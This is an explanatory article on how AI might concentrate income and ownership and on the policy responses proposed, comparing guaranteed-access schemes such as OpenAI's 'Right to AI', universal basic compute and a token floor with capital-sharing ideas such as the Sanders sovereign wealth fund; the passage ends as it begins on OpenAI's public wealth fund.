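# Political responses to AI-driven economic centralisation: mass movements, redistribution and guaranteed access to AI

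## What AI-driven economic centralisation means

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the work that people are paid to do. If it comes to do most of that work, much of the income that workers now earn could go instead to whoever owns the AI models, the chips that run them and the companies that sell them. That prospect has led to political proposals, and to much scepticism about them.

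Economic centralisation is the concentration of income, ownership and control over production in a few hands, whether private or public. An economy in which one ministry owns every data centre is as centralised as one in which a single company owns them all.

### Income, ownership and control

Centralisation takes three forms. Income can flow to a small group. A small group can own the assets that produce income. And a few firms or states can control the supply of AI, which lets them decide who may use it, at what price and on what terms.

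These forms of centralisation often occur together, but one can exist without another, so a policy that reduces one may have no effect on another. If a government owned all the computing capacity in its country and paid every citizen the same dividend from it, incomes might be quite equal while a handful of officials controlled everything. Ownership could also be concentrated while supply was dispersed, if a hundred AI companies competed fiercely but the same rich households held nearly all of their shares.

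*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, drew on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra to give reasons to expect the supply of AI to be concentrated among a few developers. AI improves with more data, better models and more compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run models), which gives the largest developers an advantage. AI also speeds up the development of further AI, which may widen a leader's advantage. Something similar could happen between countries. *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2022) described winner-takes-all dynamics that favour the most technologically advanced countries.

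None of this makes a concentrated supply of AI inevitable. Barr was exploring scenarios. In a later speech, he said that competition among AI companies had so far kept access fairly broad and that some businesses might meet most of their needs with smaller models, according to the IANS report *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026).

### How income moves from wages to owners

Economists divide national income into the labour share, paid to people for their work, and the capital share, which is most of the rest and goes to owners of assets. Many machines need people to run them. A lorry needs a driver, so a firm that buys more lorries also has to bid for more drivers. AI weakens this link between investment and demand for workers because it makes capital a closer substitute for labour.

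Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $60 to assess a claim, and a model on rented chips can do it equally well for $6. Either the clerk accepts something near $6, or the work moves to the model and the $6 goes to the model's developer and the owner of the chips. It matters a great deal politically who gets the other $54. It goes to the insurer's shareholders or, if rival insurers do the same and compete on price, to its customers.

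The size of the effect on the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily firms swap capital for labour when their relative prices change. In the standard textbook model with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K is the quantity of capital, L the quantity of labour and c a constant. Start from a labour share of 60% and let capital per worker quadruple. If σ is 2, the ratio of capital income to labour income doubles and the labour share drops to about 43%. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to a quarter of its old level and the labour share *rises* to about 86%, because workers have become the bottleneck. So more machines need not mean a smaller share for workers. The worry about AI is that it pushes σ well above one for work that only people could do before.

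Farming is the best-known case of automation that left workers better off. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that machines replaced most farm work, yet real income per US worker is now about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century. The essay also puts labour's share of national income at about two-thirds, which fits the postwar decades better than 2026, but this doesn't undermine its main point that an economy can lose most of its old jobs and still pay its workers well. That was possible because people who left farming found other work that machines could not do, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could do that other work too.

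### A worked example

If the top tenth of households receives 30% of all wages and 90% of all capital income, its share of total income is 0.30 × s + 0.90 × (1 − s), where s is the labour share. The table shows how the top tenth's share changes as s falls, with all figures given as percentages of total income.

| Labour share | Top tenth's income from wages | Top tenth's income from capital | Top tenth's total |
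|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| 40 | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| 20 | 6 | 72 | 78 |

In this example, the top tenth ends up with 78% of all income, up from 54%, only because income has moved from wages, which are spread fairly widely, to capital income, which is not. Share ownership and wage inequality do not change.

The share held by the other nine-tenths falls from 46% to 22%. Whether this makes them poorer in absolute terms depends on growth. They have as much in total as before once the economy reaches about 2.1 times its original size. At 2.5% a year, roughly the recent US rate, that takes thirty years. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that believers in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) expect growth of 20–30% a year. At that rate, it takes three or four years. One can therefore consistently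 expect both extreme centralisation and rising living standards.

The 90% figure is probably too high for a real economy, because capital income includes returns on housing and pensions, which are much more widely owned than large share portfolios.

### What the US figures show so far

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production in the country. 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Profits have grown faster than pay, which has not necessarily fallen.

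The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) uses a different measure, so the gap between 52.8% and 49.6% is not a one-quarter drop. On that measure, the labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to Barr's November speech, summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The decline quickened after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

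Ownership is far more concentrated than pay. In the second quarter of 2026, the wealthiest tenth of households owned 88% of the shares and mutual funds that households held outside pensions and retirement accounts, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026). The next four-tenths owned 11%, and the bottom half owned 0.6%. Including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's figure to about 82%.

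AI has probably caused little of this so far, though nobody can give an exact figure because none of these series separates out AI's effect.

One reason to think so is that the labour share had been falling for two decades before chatbots went on sale. Middle-class shareholding also began to decline before then. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the share held by households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth fell from 21.2% in mid-2002 to 11.0% in 2019, and has since moved between about 11% and 12.5%.

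The spread of profits across industries supports the same conclusion. In *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) compared 2019 with the second quarter of 2026, a period in which the US economy grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation. Profits rose 303% in computers and electronics, which is consistent with AI driving the increase, but they also rose 292% in chemicals, which largely means drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels.

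AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work. International Business Times reported that new weekly claims for US unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest in decades by early December 2026. Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026) that Barr saw "relatively little displacement" to date and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, but also early signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

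AI could be partly responsible for the fall in the labour share even though the job market has been resilient. It can raise the capital share without eliminating any jobs, by increasing the profits of chipmakers and cloud companies, and the steepest part of the fall coincides with the AI investment boom. Barr listed three explanations from research on the longer decline: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger companies, and weaker bargaining power. AI could add to all three, but they predate it.

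The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), based on a survey it runs every three years, reports that median family income rose 7% after inflation while the mean fell 6%, which suggests that income inequality narrowed slightly. Families report their income for the year before the survey, so these figures compare 2021 with 2024 and miss the recent steep fall in the labour share. Even so, they are a reason not to treat a smaller labour share as proof that inequality between families has already grown.

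The case for acting now therefore rests mostly on a forecast. The present figures do show that capital ownership is already concentrated, so if AI begins to move income from wages to capital on a large scale, most of that income will go to the households that own most of the capital now.

### From inequality to weaker democracy

In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), Stephanie Bell, a researcher at the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Anton Korinek gave an influential account of why AI-driven inequality could be a political problem even if growth leaves nearly everyone better off. They argued that it could undermine democratic government, and that this danger is separate from the more familiar one of deepfakes and misinformation.

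They see two channels, elite influence and popular discontent. In the first, the wealthy gain more sway over policy as wealth concentrates, and corruption grows. In the second, people who feel that the economy has left them behind lose faith in democratic institutions and turn to populists. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, adds that rich people can outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and media, and that ordinary people take less part in politics when they doubt that they are getting a fair share.

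Both channels then reinforce themselves, because a weakened democracy is less able to pass the taxes and regulations that would restrain inequality. Inequality grows, and democracy weakens further. Bell and Korinek's later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), warned that a sudden shock, such as mass displacement of workers, could speed this up and leave society in a lasting new state, with much wider income gaps and less say for ordinary citizens.

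A loop of this kind doesn't have to grow without limit. If each round adds half as much inequality as the one before, the total rise levels off at twice the initial one. If each round adds at least as much as the last, inequality keeps growing unless something outside the loop stops it. The strength of the loop under AI is still guesswork, because the shock that would test it hasn't happened. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, accepts that AI may bring social tension and democratic instability, but thinks that higher growth and democratic governments' capacity to respond may soften the effect. Voters can also act on their discontent through elections. Reuters described the US midterm elections of November 2026 as having swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out, which looks as much like voters correcting a course as like democracy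 decaying.

Bell and Korinek's remedies mostly aim to keep people in paid work with some bargaining power. They propose strengthening unions, removing tax advantages for automation, enforcing competition law and steering AI towards helping workers. They turn to other ways of distributing income only if labour markets fail. Other writers make the more drastic argument that states would stop needing their citizens.

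### Sharing the gains, and rights to AI

Redistribution means taxing income or wealth after people have earned it and transferring it to others. Predistribution means spreading ownership or access beforehand, so that market incomes are less unequal. In *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, Gardels favours predistribution, arguing that taxes and transfers leave the pattern of ownership unchanged.

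The worked example shows that either change would have to be large. Suppose the labour share has fallen to 20% and a government wants to bring the top tenth's share of income back down from 78% to 54%. It could tax all capital income at 37.5% and divide the proceeds equally among everyone, or it could spread ownership until the top tenth received 60% of capital income rather than 90%. The arithmetic ignores existing taxes and any change in how people invest.

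Guaranteed access to AI could be a negative or a positive right. A negative right is a claim not to be stopped from having something, as with freedom of the press, while a positive right is a claim that someone must provide it, as with free schooling. A negative right to AI might prevent a government from banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It would cost the state little, but would do little for a person who can't afford a computer. A positive right would help that person, but legislators would have to decide how much AI each person gets, of what quality, and who pays.

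Four positions have formed around these ideas. Supporters of guaranteed access want an AI entitlement, which would give every person a legal right to some amount or quality of AI use. Supporters of shared income or ownership want to give everyone part of the money that AI earns, or a stake in the assets that earn it. Those who put a mass movement first think the owners of AI will concede neither until people are organised enough to pressure them by striking, voting, protesting or revolting. Defenders of markets expect competition among AI suppliers to cut prices and spread the gains more widely than a government scheme would, without giving the state control of the technology.

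## The case for guaranteeing everyone access to AI

Employers, insurers, schools and lawyers now use AI, so people without it have to work, study and protect their interests in competition with people who have it. Supporters of guaranteed access think people without AI can't do this on fair terms, and some also doubt that prices will fall soon enough to help them.

### Work, learning and self-defence

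AI increasingly affects how much one person can get done. According to OpenAI's *AI for human agency*, a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much compute as a typical user and can produce more valuable work as a result. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, and the figure doesn't establish that using more compute makes work more valuable. A software engineer, for example, may use more compute because her work suited AI to begin with. Still, the figure suggests that people with access to AI use it very unequally, so guaranteeing access may not be enough to even out its benefits.

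Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, applies the argument to firms in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026). Large companies spend millions of dollars on tokens, the small units of text that suppliers use to measure and price AI output. The money pays for agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, while a family shop has to wait for costs to fall. He uses "tokenocracy" to mean a country in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to whoever has the biggest AI budget.

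The Manila Bulletin column *Make access to AI a human right* (2025) argues that rights to education, work and information presume some practical means of exercising them, and that AI is becoming that means. For example, a student whose district has no chemistry teacher can learn from an AI tutor, and a farmer can ask about pests in her own language.

The argument from self-defence is different because it applies even to people who don't want AI. A tenant who was content without it becomes worse off once her landlord's lawyer starts using it against her. The columnist extends this to hiring, credit and public services, where people need their own tools to check and challenge automated decisions.

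Frazier supports the legal version with two figures. Representation in removal proceedings lowers a person's chance of removal by 35 percentage points. In work by Julian Nyarko of Stanford, law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' 75% of the time. Neither figure measures how a tenant using a chatbot would fare in a dispute, because a lawyer also files papers and argues in court, and the professors judged only written answers. Still, many people without lawyers lose because they don't know which defences they have or when a deadline falls, and AI can help with both.

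The case for acting early rests on precedent. Rural Americans waited decades for electricity, and millions still lack affordable broadband. Frazier blames policy for both delays and expects the gap in access to AI to widen unless Congress intervenes.

Guaranteeing access to AI does not require equal use. The Manila Bulletin columnist asks for a minimum level of affordable, reliable and private AI, provided partly through libraries, schools and clinics, and for a right to opt out and reach a human being. South Korea has a national programme, but most of the detailed proposals are American. They differ over who pays, who supplies the AI, what each person receives and whether they can sell it.

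### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, proposed a "Right to AI" in August 2025. As Lehane (2025) set it out in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, it has six elements:

- *Compute* covers the data centres, chips and energy needed to serve everyone.
- *Public benefit* means that governments use AI in education, health care and other services.
- *Choice* means that people can switch products and take their data and preferences with them.
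- *Literacy* means teaching people to use AI, at school and at work.
- *Improvement* means that the AI available to the public keeps getting better.
- *Safety* means testing systems and holding them to account, so that they don't deceive or manipulate their users.

This gives individuals a useful free tool. Lehane noted that most users of OpenAI's products are already on free tiers, and he excluded "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems", meaning the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI kept to that position in its April 2026 policy paper. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes a passage saying that some systems may need safety controls, and that taking part in the economy should depend on useful, affordable and private AI rather than on the most powerful models.

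The exclusion makes sense because a model that can find security holes for a programmer can also find them for a criminal. The word "unmediated" also allows for products that run on a frontier model behind safeguards. But if economic advantage comes mainly from the best models, this version of the right does not change who has that advantage.

It is also unclear what the right would entitle anyone to. Lehane did not say how much use it would cover or who would enforce it. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of the April paper, describes the aim as treating AI as essential infrastructure, with training and affordable, widespread access. A free tier is a company's commercial decision, and the company can narrow it as quickly as it can widen it. In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, regretted that technology at the level of GPT-4, then the company's best model,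 was too expensive to give to free users. Later that month, OpenAI gave them limited access to a model of that class.

The "Right to AI" is closer to a policy goal than to a legal entitlement to AI, and it gives users nothing they could sell. Investors and paying customers pay for the free tier, while taxpayers would pay for training, public procurement and perhaps some infrastructure.

### Altman's universal basic compute

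Altman made a more radical suggestion in the May 2024 interview, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes. He wondered whether everybody might receive a share of the computing capacity behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research.

Sam Altman presented universal basic compute as a possible successor to universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. He had long supported cash payments and had backed a large trial that, according to TechSpot, gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. Compute appealed to him because each person would "own part of the productivity" instead of receiving dollars.

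Unlike a fixed cash payment, a share of AI computing capacity changes in value with the rental price of computing. Suppose a provider's capacity rents for $100 billion a year and a fifth of it is divided equally among 250 million adults. Each share is worth $80 a year. If capacity then grows tenfold and the rental price per unit falls by three-quarters, each share is worth $200. If the price falls by 95%, the share is worth only $40, although it provides ten times as much computing as before. People who use their share gain in both cases, but people who sell it gain only if the price falls by less than 90%.

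Letting people resell their guaranteed AI capacity would also affect who controls AI. People who are short of money would tend to sell, probably to companies that can make better use of it. Incomes would become somewhat more equal, but the same firms would still run the machines.

Altman never said who would pay. OpenAI's shareholders would bear the cost if the company gave the capacity away, and taxpayers would if a government bought it. Frazier thinks the idea deserves exploration, but he argues that relying on a single private company for everyone's allowance would risk "a tokenocracy of a different sort".

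### Altman's move towards ownership

Altman's view then shifted in steps. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", though he saw problems with it.

By July 2025 Sam Altman was talking about "universal basic wealth". eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* summarises an interview in which he said that people want a stake in the future more than a monthly cheque, and floated dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all people to use, sell or pool. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as suggesting a trillion tokens each. At $1 per million tokens, each person's share would be worth $1 million, and providing it to eight billion people would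 cost about seventy times annual world output. The figure makes sense only if tokens become enormously cheaper.

In 2026 Altman said that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had, as Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. He now favoured collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". In June he met Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just proposed that the public take half of the big AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking...*, report that he supported public equity but not at 50%. A month later he was floating 5% from each leading company for US sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...*

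This was partly a return to an older idea. Gardels recalls Altman's 2021 proposal to tax large companies each year at 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares to a public fund. Altman also remained interested in access. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he envisaged intelligence sold as a utility, like water or electricity. Together, his later remarks suggest that people would buy AI much as they buy power, and would receive part of the owners' returns to help them pay for it. Access would then depend on income, and people would be guaranteed shares rather than AI itself.

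### Frazier's token floor

Frazier's proposal is the only one of the four that resembles a working benefit programme. Congress would create an AI Access Fund and direct the Treasury to negotiate bulk purchases from certified AI providers. Every American would get a monthly allocation of tokens to spend on any certified model. The money would come either from a charge on the revenue of frontier providers above a certain size, or from the Universal Service Fund, which uses payments from telecommunications companies to subsidise telephone and internet access.

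His example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer to deny a claim, and her largest competitor to streamline its supply chain and undercut her prices. Maria has a smartphone and a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges. With the token floor, she could get legal help, business planning and translation from whichever model she preferred.

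The tokens would help with some of Maria's problems more than others. Evictions and claims are governed by rules, so a reasonably good model with enough capacity to read her lease and her policy could tell her how to respond to the eviction notice and the denied claim. The competitor is harder to deal with because it already has the advantage of buying more beef than she does, and AI multiplies that advantage. Maria might still plan her purchases better, but she would have only a ration of tokens, while the company could buy as many as it likes.

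Frazier also distinguishes his plan from one by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta intends to give everyone free or affordable access and to let paying users get extra compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism". In Frazier's view, an auction doesn't guarantee access, because it gives capacity to the highest bidder, and when demand is high Maria's landlord can outbid her.

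The cost depends on how many tokens each person would get, which Frazier doesn't specify. An allocation worth $10 a month for about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $41 billion a year before any bulk discount. The Universal Service Fund has recently paid out between $8 billion and $9 billion a year. If the government diverted all of it, each American would get about $2 of AI a month, and rural and low-income households would lose the subsidies that help them get online. That would conflict with Frazier's own concern about broadband. A charge on AI companies would avoid this conflict, but a 5% charge would raise $41 billion only if it applied to about $816 billion of annual revenue. A smaller allocation, or one that people have to claim, would cost less.

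### A personal AI loyal to its user

Maria's tokens would buy her time on models that follow rules set by their developers. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, proposes something more personal. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies will stop investing in people whose work they no longer need. The "diffuse" part of their programme therefore aims to keep as many people as possible economically useful, and then to keep them as owners.

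Aligning a model means training it to pursue certain goals. Developers usually align models with a company's statement of values or some general idea of what people want. Drago and Laine would align each person's AI closely with that person. This would create an economy of agents, each tied to one person. An agent would draw on that person's judgement, taste and local knowledge and earn income for her, and the state would tax her income instead of the agent's activities. Maria's agent, for instance, might know her recipes, her suppliers and what her regulars order, and negotiate with wholesalers on her behalf.

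An agent of this kind is only as loyal as the company hosting it allows. Daly makes this point in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, criticising Zuckerberg's plan for billions of people to run agents on infrastructure that one company owns and updates. "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom," he writes. Drago and Laine therefore want people to run powerful models on their own hardware, and eventually want every home to have a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI. They admit that this is expensive for now compared with using data centres, which cut costs by pooling requests from many users. In the meantime they suggest confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a data centre's machines with verifiable guarantees of privacy and security.

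They also favour open-weight models, which put downward pressure on prices. They worry about a system that does most of a skilled job for $20,000 a year. A company would pay that to replace an employee, but few employees could afford to buy the system and sell its work themselves. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as senior executives or directors, so that ownership at the top stays with people.

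Drago and Laine treat risk in almost the opposite way to Lehane. OpenAI would keep some systems under control, while Drago and Laine would spend heavily on defences to make it safe to spread powerful AI widely, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software. Their programme is the most dangerous of the four if those defences come late.

The programme also depends on people remaining useful for a while. In 2025 Drago and Laine expected this to last at least a few years, partly because of measurements by METR, a group that tests how long a task AI can complete. On the trend they used, it would take almost nine years for models to become able to finish year-long tasks with 80% accuracy. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) has since put the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months, roughly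 half what it was when Drago and Laine wrote. Maria's judgement may keep its market value for less time than they hoped.

### The four designs compared

| Design | Who pays | Who supplies the AI | What each person receives | Can she sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to AI" (Lehane) | AI companies for free tiers; taxpayers for training and public services | Competing AI companies | Useful free tools, in no fixed amount, without unmediated frontier access | No |
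| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024) | Unspecified | OpenAI | An equal slice of computing capacity | Yes |
| Token floor (Frazier) | Large AI companies through a levy, or the Universal Service Fund | Any certified provider | A monthly allocation of tokens for any certified model | Frazier makes no provision for it |
| Personal AI (Drago and Laine) | Mostly the user | Open-source developers, the user's own hardware, rented private compute | An agent aligned with her, and the income it earns | She can sell its work |

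A government could combine some of these. If it certified companies that host open-weight models, Maria could spend her tokens running a model she had adapted herself. That would give her something close to Drago and Laine's personal agent without her buying the hardware.

Weeks raises the more basic objection that nobody can pay rent with compute. People can spend cash on rent, food or an AI subscription, so it isn't obvious why a government should choose for them. Letting people resell their compute weakens the objection, but it also turns the entitlement into an indirect cash payment whose value changes with the price of compute.

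Bulk buying can sometimes make giving people AI access better than giving them cash. If the Treasury can buy $10 of AI tokens for $6, a person who values them at $8 is better off with the tokens than with the $6, though a person who values them at $3 would rather have the money. So the case for providing AI in kind is strongest for people who would use a lot of it and can't get a comparable price on their own, and weak for people whose main problem is paying the rent.

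### Whether access is a subsidy to AI companies

Two of the four designs came from executives of OpenAI, which would supply the AI. The obvious suspicion is that the company wants the public to pay for its growth and is giving that subsidy an attractive name. Bonnie Watson Coleman, a US representative who has introduced basic-income legislation, said of the industry's enthusiasm for such ideas: "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business."

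In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that OpenAI seeks government support for energy infrastructure in the name of communities that often bear the most direct costs of data centres. The "Right to AI" section of OpenAI's paper invokes schools, libraries and underserved communities, and considers subsidised access for them. The paper then asks governments to speed up the building of energy infrastructure for AI with investment credits and subsidies.

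Salvaggio also compares OpenAI's proposals with its lobbying. The company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that paired safety rules for large models with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI's opposition is awkward for a company that now advocates wider access, but CalCompute was only one part of the bill, and Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to state-level regulation or to the bill's details.

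The Decoder reports that the same paper recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, which is some evidence that the company wants more than a subsidy. But a company can endorse taxes in a paper and still oppose them when a bill comes up for a vote, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has said she doubts that the companies would accept the taxes such schemes need.

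A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be a good one, so it matters more where the money would go. Frazier would require federal tokens to be redeemable with any certified provider, so that Maria "chooses her model the way she chooses her bank". He argues that this would keep the programme from becoming a corporate subsidy, since no company would get the money unless people picked its model.

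The reply addresses favouritism towards one company, but it doesn't show that the industry as a whole gets no subsidy. That depends on which source of money Congress chooses. If the money comes from the Universal Service Fund, AI companies gain billions of dollars in sales and contribute nothing, whereas under a levy they supply the money themselves, though they may pass some of the cost on to paying customers.

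A levy could even favour smaller companies. Suppose three providers earn 60%, 30% and 10% of the industry's revenue, and a proportional levy with no exemptions raises $10 billion. If people spend 40%, 30% and 30% of their tokens with them, the largest pays $6 billion and gets back $4 billion in sales, while the smallest pays $1 billion and gets back $3 billion. But if people stick with the name they know and spend 80% of their tokens with the largest provider, that provider pays $6 billion and gets back $8 billion.

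Much therefore depends on whether people switch services, and the comparison with banks is discouraging because people seldom change banks. A chatbot that has two years of Maria's accounts and correspondence would be just as hard to leave, even if she could spend her tokens anywhere. Frazier's plan needs Lehane's element of choice, which would let people carry their data and preferences to another service. At least one proposal in Congress, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), moves in this direction by calling for interoperable AI markets. Certification standards need similar care, because if only the largest companies can afford to meet them, Maria will have very few models to choose from.

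## The case for sharing AI income and ownership

Tokens might help Maria answer her landlord's lawyer, but they wouldn't make her a part-owner of the company that supplies them. Even if people can earn more by using AI, the profit from supplying it goes to the company's shareholders.

The extra income workers earn by using AI may not last. A freelance translator who can produce five times as many pages with AI does well as long as other translators can't. Once they all can, competition will push down the price of a page, and most of the gain will go to their clients. Guaranteeing everyone access to AI would make this happen sooner. Gardels therefore wants many more people to "own the robots".

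In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders says that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. This gives the public some claim on the proceeds, but it doesn't settle how large that claim is, because engineers, chips and electricity also went into the models. Nor does it explain why only Americans should be paid, when people all over the world contributed that knowledge and work. The argument from lost wages is easier to turn into policy because it gives at least a rough idea of how much people would need.

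### Four ways to share what AI earns

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main schemes on the assumption that each has the same amount of money to distribute. Both authors work at Epoch AI, a research group. Besides universal basic income and a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to citizens, they consider two other schemes:

- *Universal basic services* means free public services that cover all basic needs. Norway and Sweden go part of the way, though people there still pay for food and housing.
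- *Universal basic capital* gives each person income-producing assets of her own, such as shares in AI companies or in the whole stock market, perhaps with limits on selling them.

Trammell and Ho think the debate is mainly about how much control people get over the capital, and less about the form of the benefit. Universal basic income gives them the least, because they can influence companies only by electing politicians to tax and regulate firms that do business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder. If an AI company moves to Dubai, the US government may lose much of its power to tax it, but a US fund that owns a tenth of the company will still receive a tenth of the dividends.

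Universal basic capital goes further, since citizens receive the dividends and cast the votes themselves. At the extreme, Trammell and Ho imagine "kill switches" that would let people shut down machinery they own. Universal basic services has no fixed place on the scale, because a government could pay for free clinics out of taxes or a fund's returns, and citizens' control over capital would depend on which it chose.

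Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund could in some ways give citizens more control than scattered private holdings. If 340 million Americans divided 5% of a company equally, each would own less than one six-billionth of it, and few would read the papers before a shareholders' meeting. One fund voting the whole 5% would have more influence. How much control citizens gained would depend largely on whether the fund really was democratically run.

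### Why give people capital instead of cash

People who receive cash can invest it in shares, bonds or a family farm, or spend it on something they need more, such as a new boiler. Trammell and Ho think a government needs a reason to make this choice for them, just as it needs one to hand out food stamps instead of cash, and they offer three.

People may save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to always being able to fall back on work. This is a reasonable argument for giving them shares instead of cash, but only if the scheme limits sales. Otherwise people who would have spent the cash will sell the shares, just as people short of money would sell Altman's universal basic compute.

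Ownership also affects people other than the owner. Suppose everyone gets $20,000 of AI shares. It makes sense for someone with debts to sell, and her sale alone doesn't change who controls the companies. But if 200 million people sell, a few buyers may end up with enough economic power to dominate politics, which would affect the sellers too. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' view that widespread gun ownership protected gun owners' neighbours as well as the owners. This is probably the best argument for transferring capital, because it applies even if everyone manages money sensibly, but it is also the most speculative.

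Finally, a large fund may do some things more efficiently than millions of small investors. It can study a shareholder vote once on everyone's behalf, and it can buy into private companies that are closed to most people. That access matters now because the public can't buy OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange. It will matter less if OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, as it reportedly plans to (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

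These reasons conflict, because one big public fund would be cheaper to manage but would risk concentrating control by putting so many votes in one place. The most prominent US proposals have nevertheless favoured a public fund.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Its definition of AI business includes AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations.

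Companies would pay with newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, which would halve each existing owner's stake but take no cash from the company. The Treasury would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders could not give it only non-voting stock. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

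Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not hold shares in the companies, and would have to wait five years after leaving before taking a job with one.

The commission would cast the fund's votes and send as many representatives to each company's board as those votes allowed. Its mandate is to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the representatives could pursue these goals even at the expense of other shareholders. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority but could not pass a proposal alone. This fits Sanders's stated aim of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign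 wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on direct payments to Americans, and on health care, education and housing. The scheme would combine a sovereign wealth fund with a small universal basic income and some universal basic services.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the AI businesses it covers are worth about $14 trillion. Deutscher reports a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI in November and a hoped-for $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, another leading developer, when it sells shares to the public. Half of their combined value is about $1.4 trillion, or a fifth of Sanders's total. Most of the fund would therefore have to consist of shares in chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI arms of larger technology companies.

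### OpenAI's public wealth fund and the 5% stake

Two months earlier, OpenAI had made its own proposals in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), including a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

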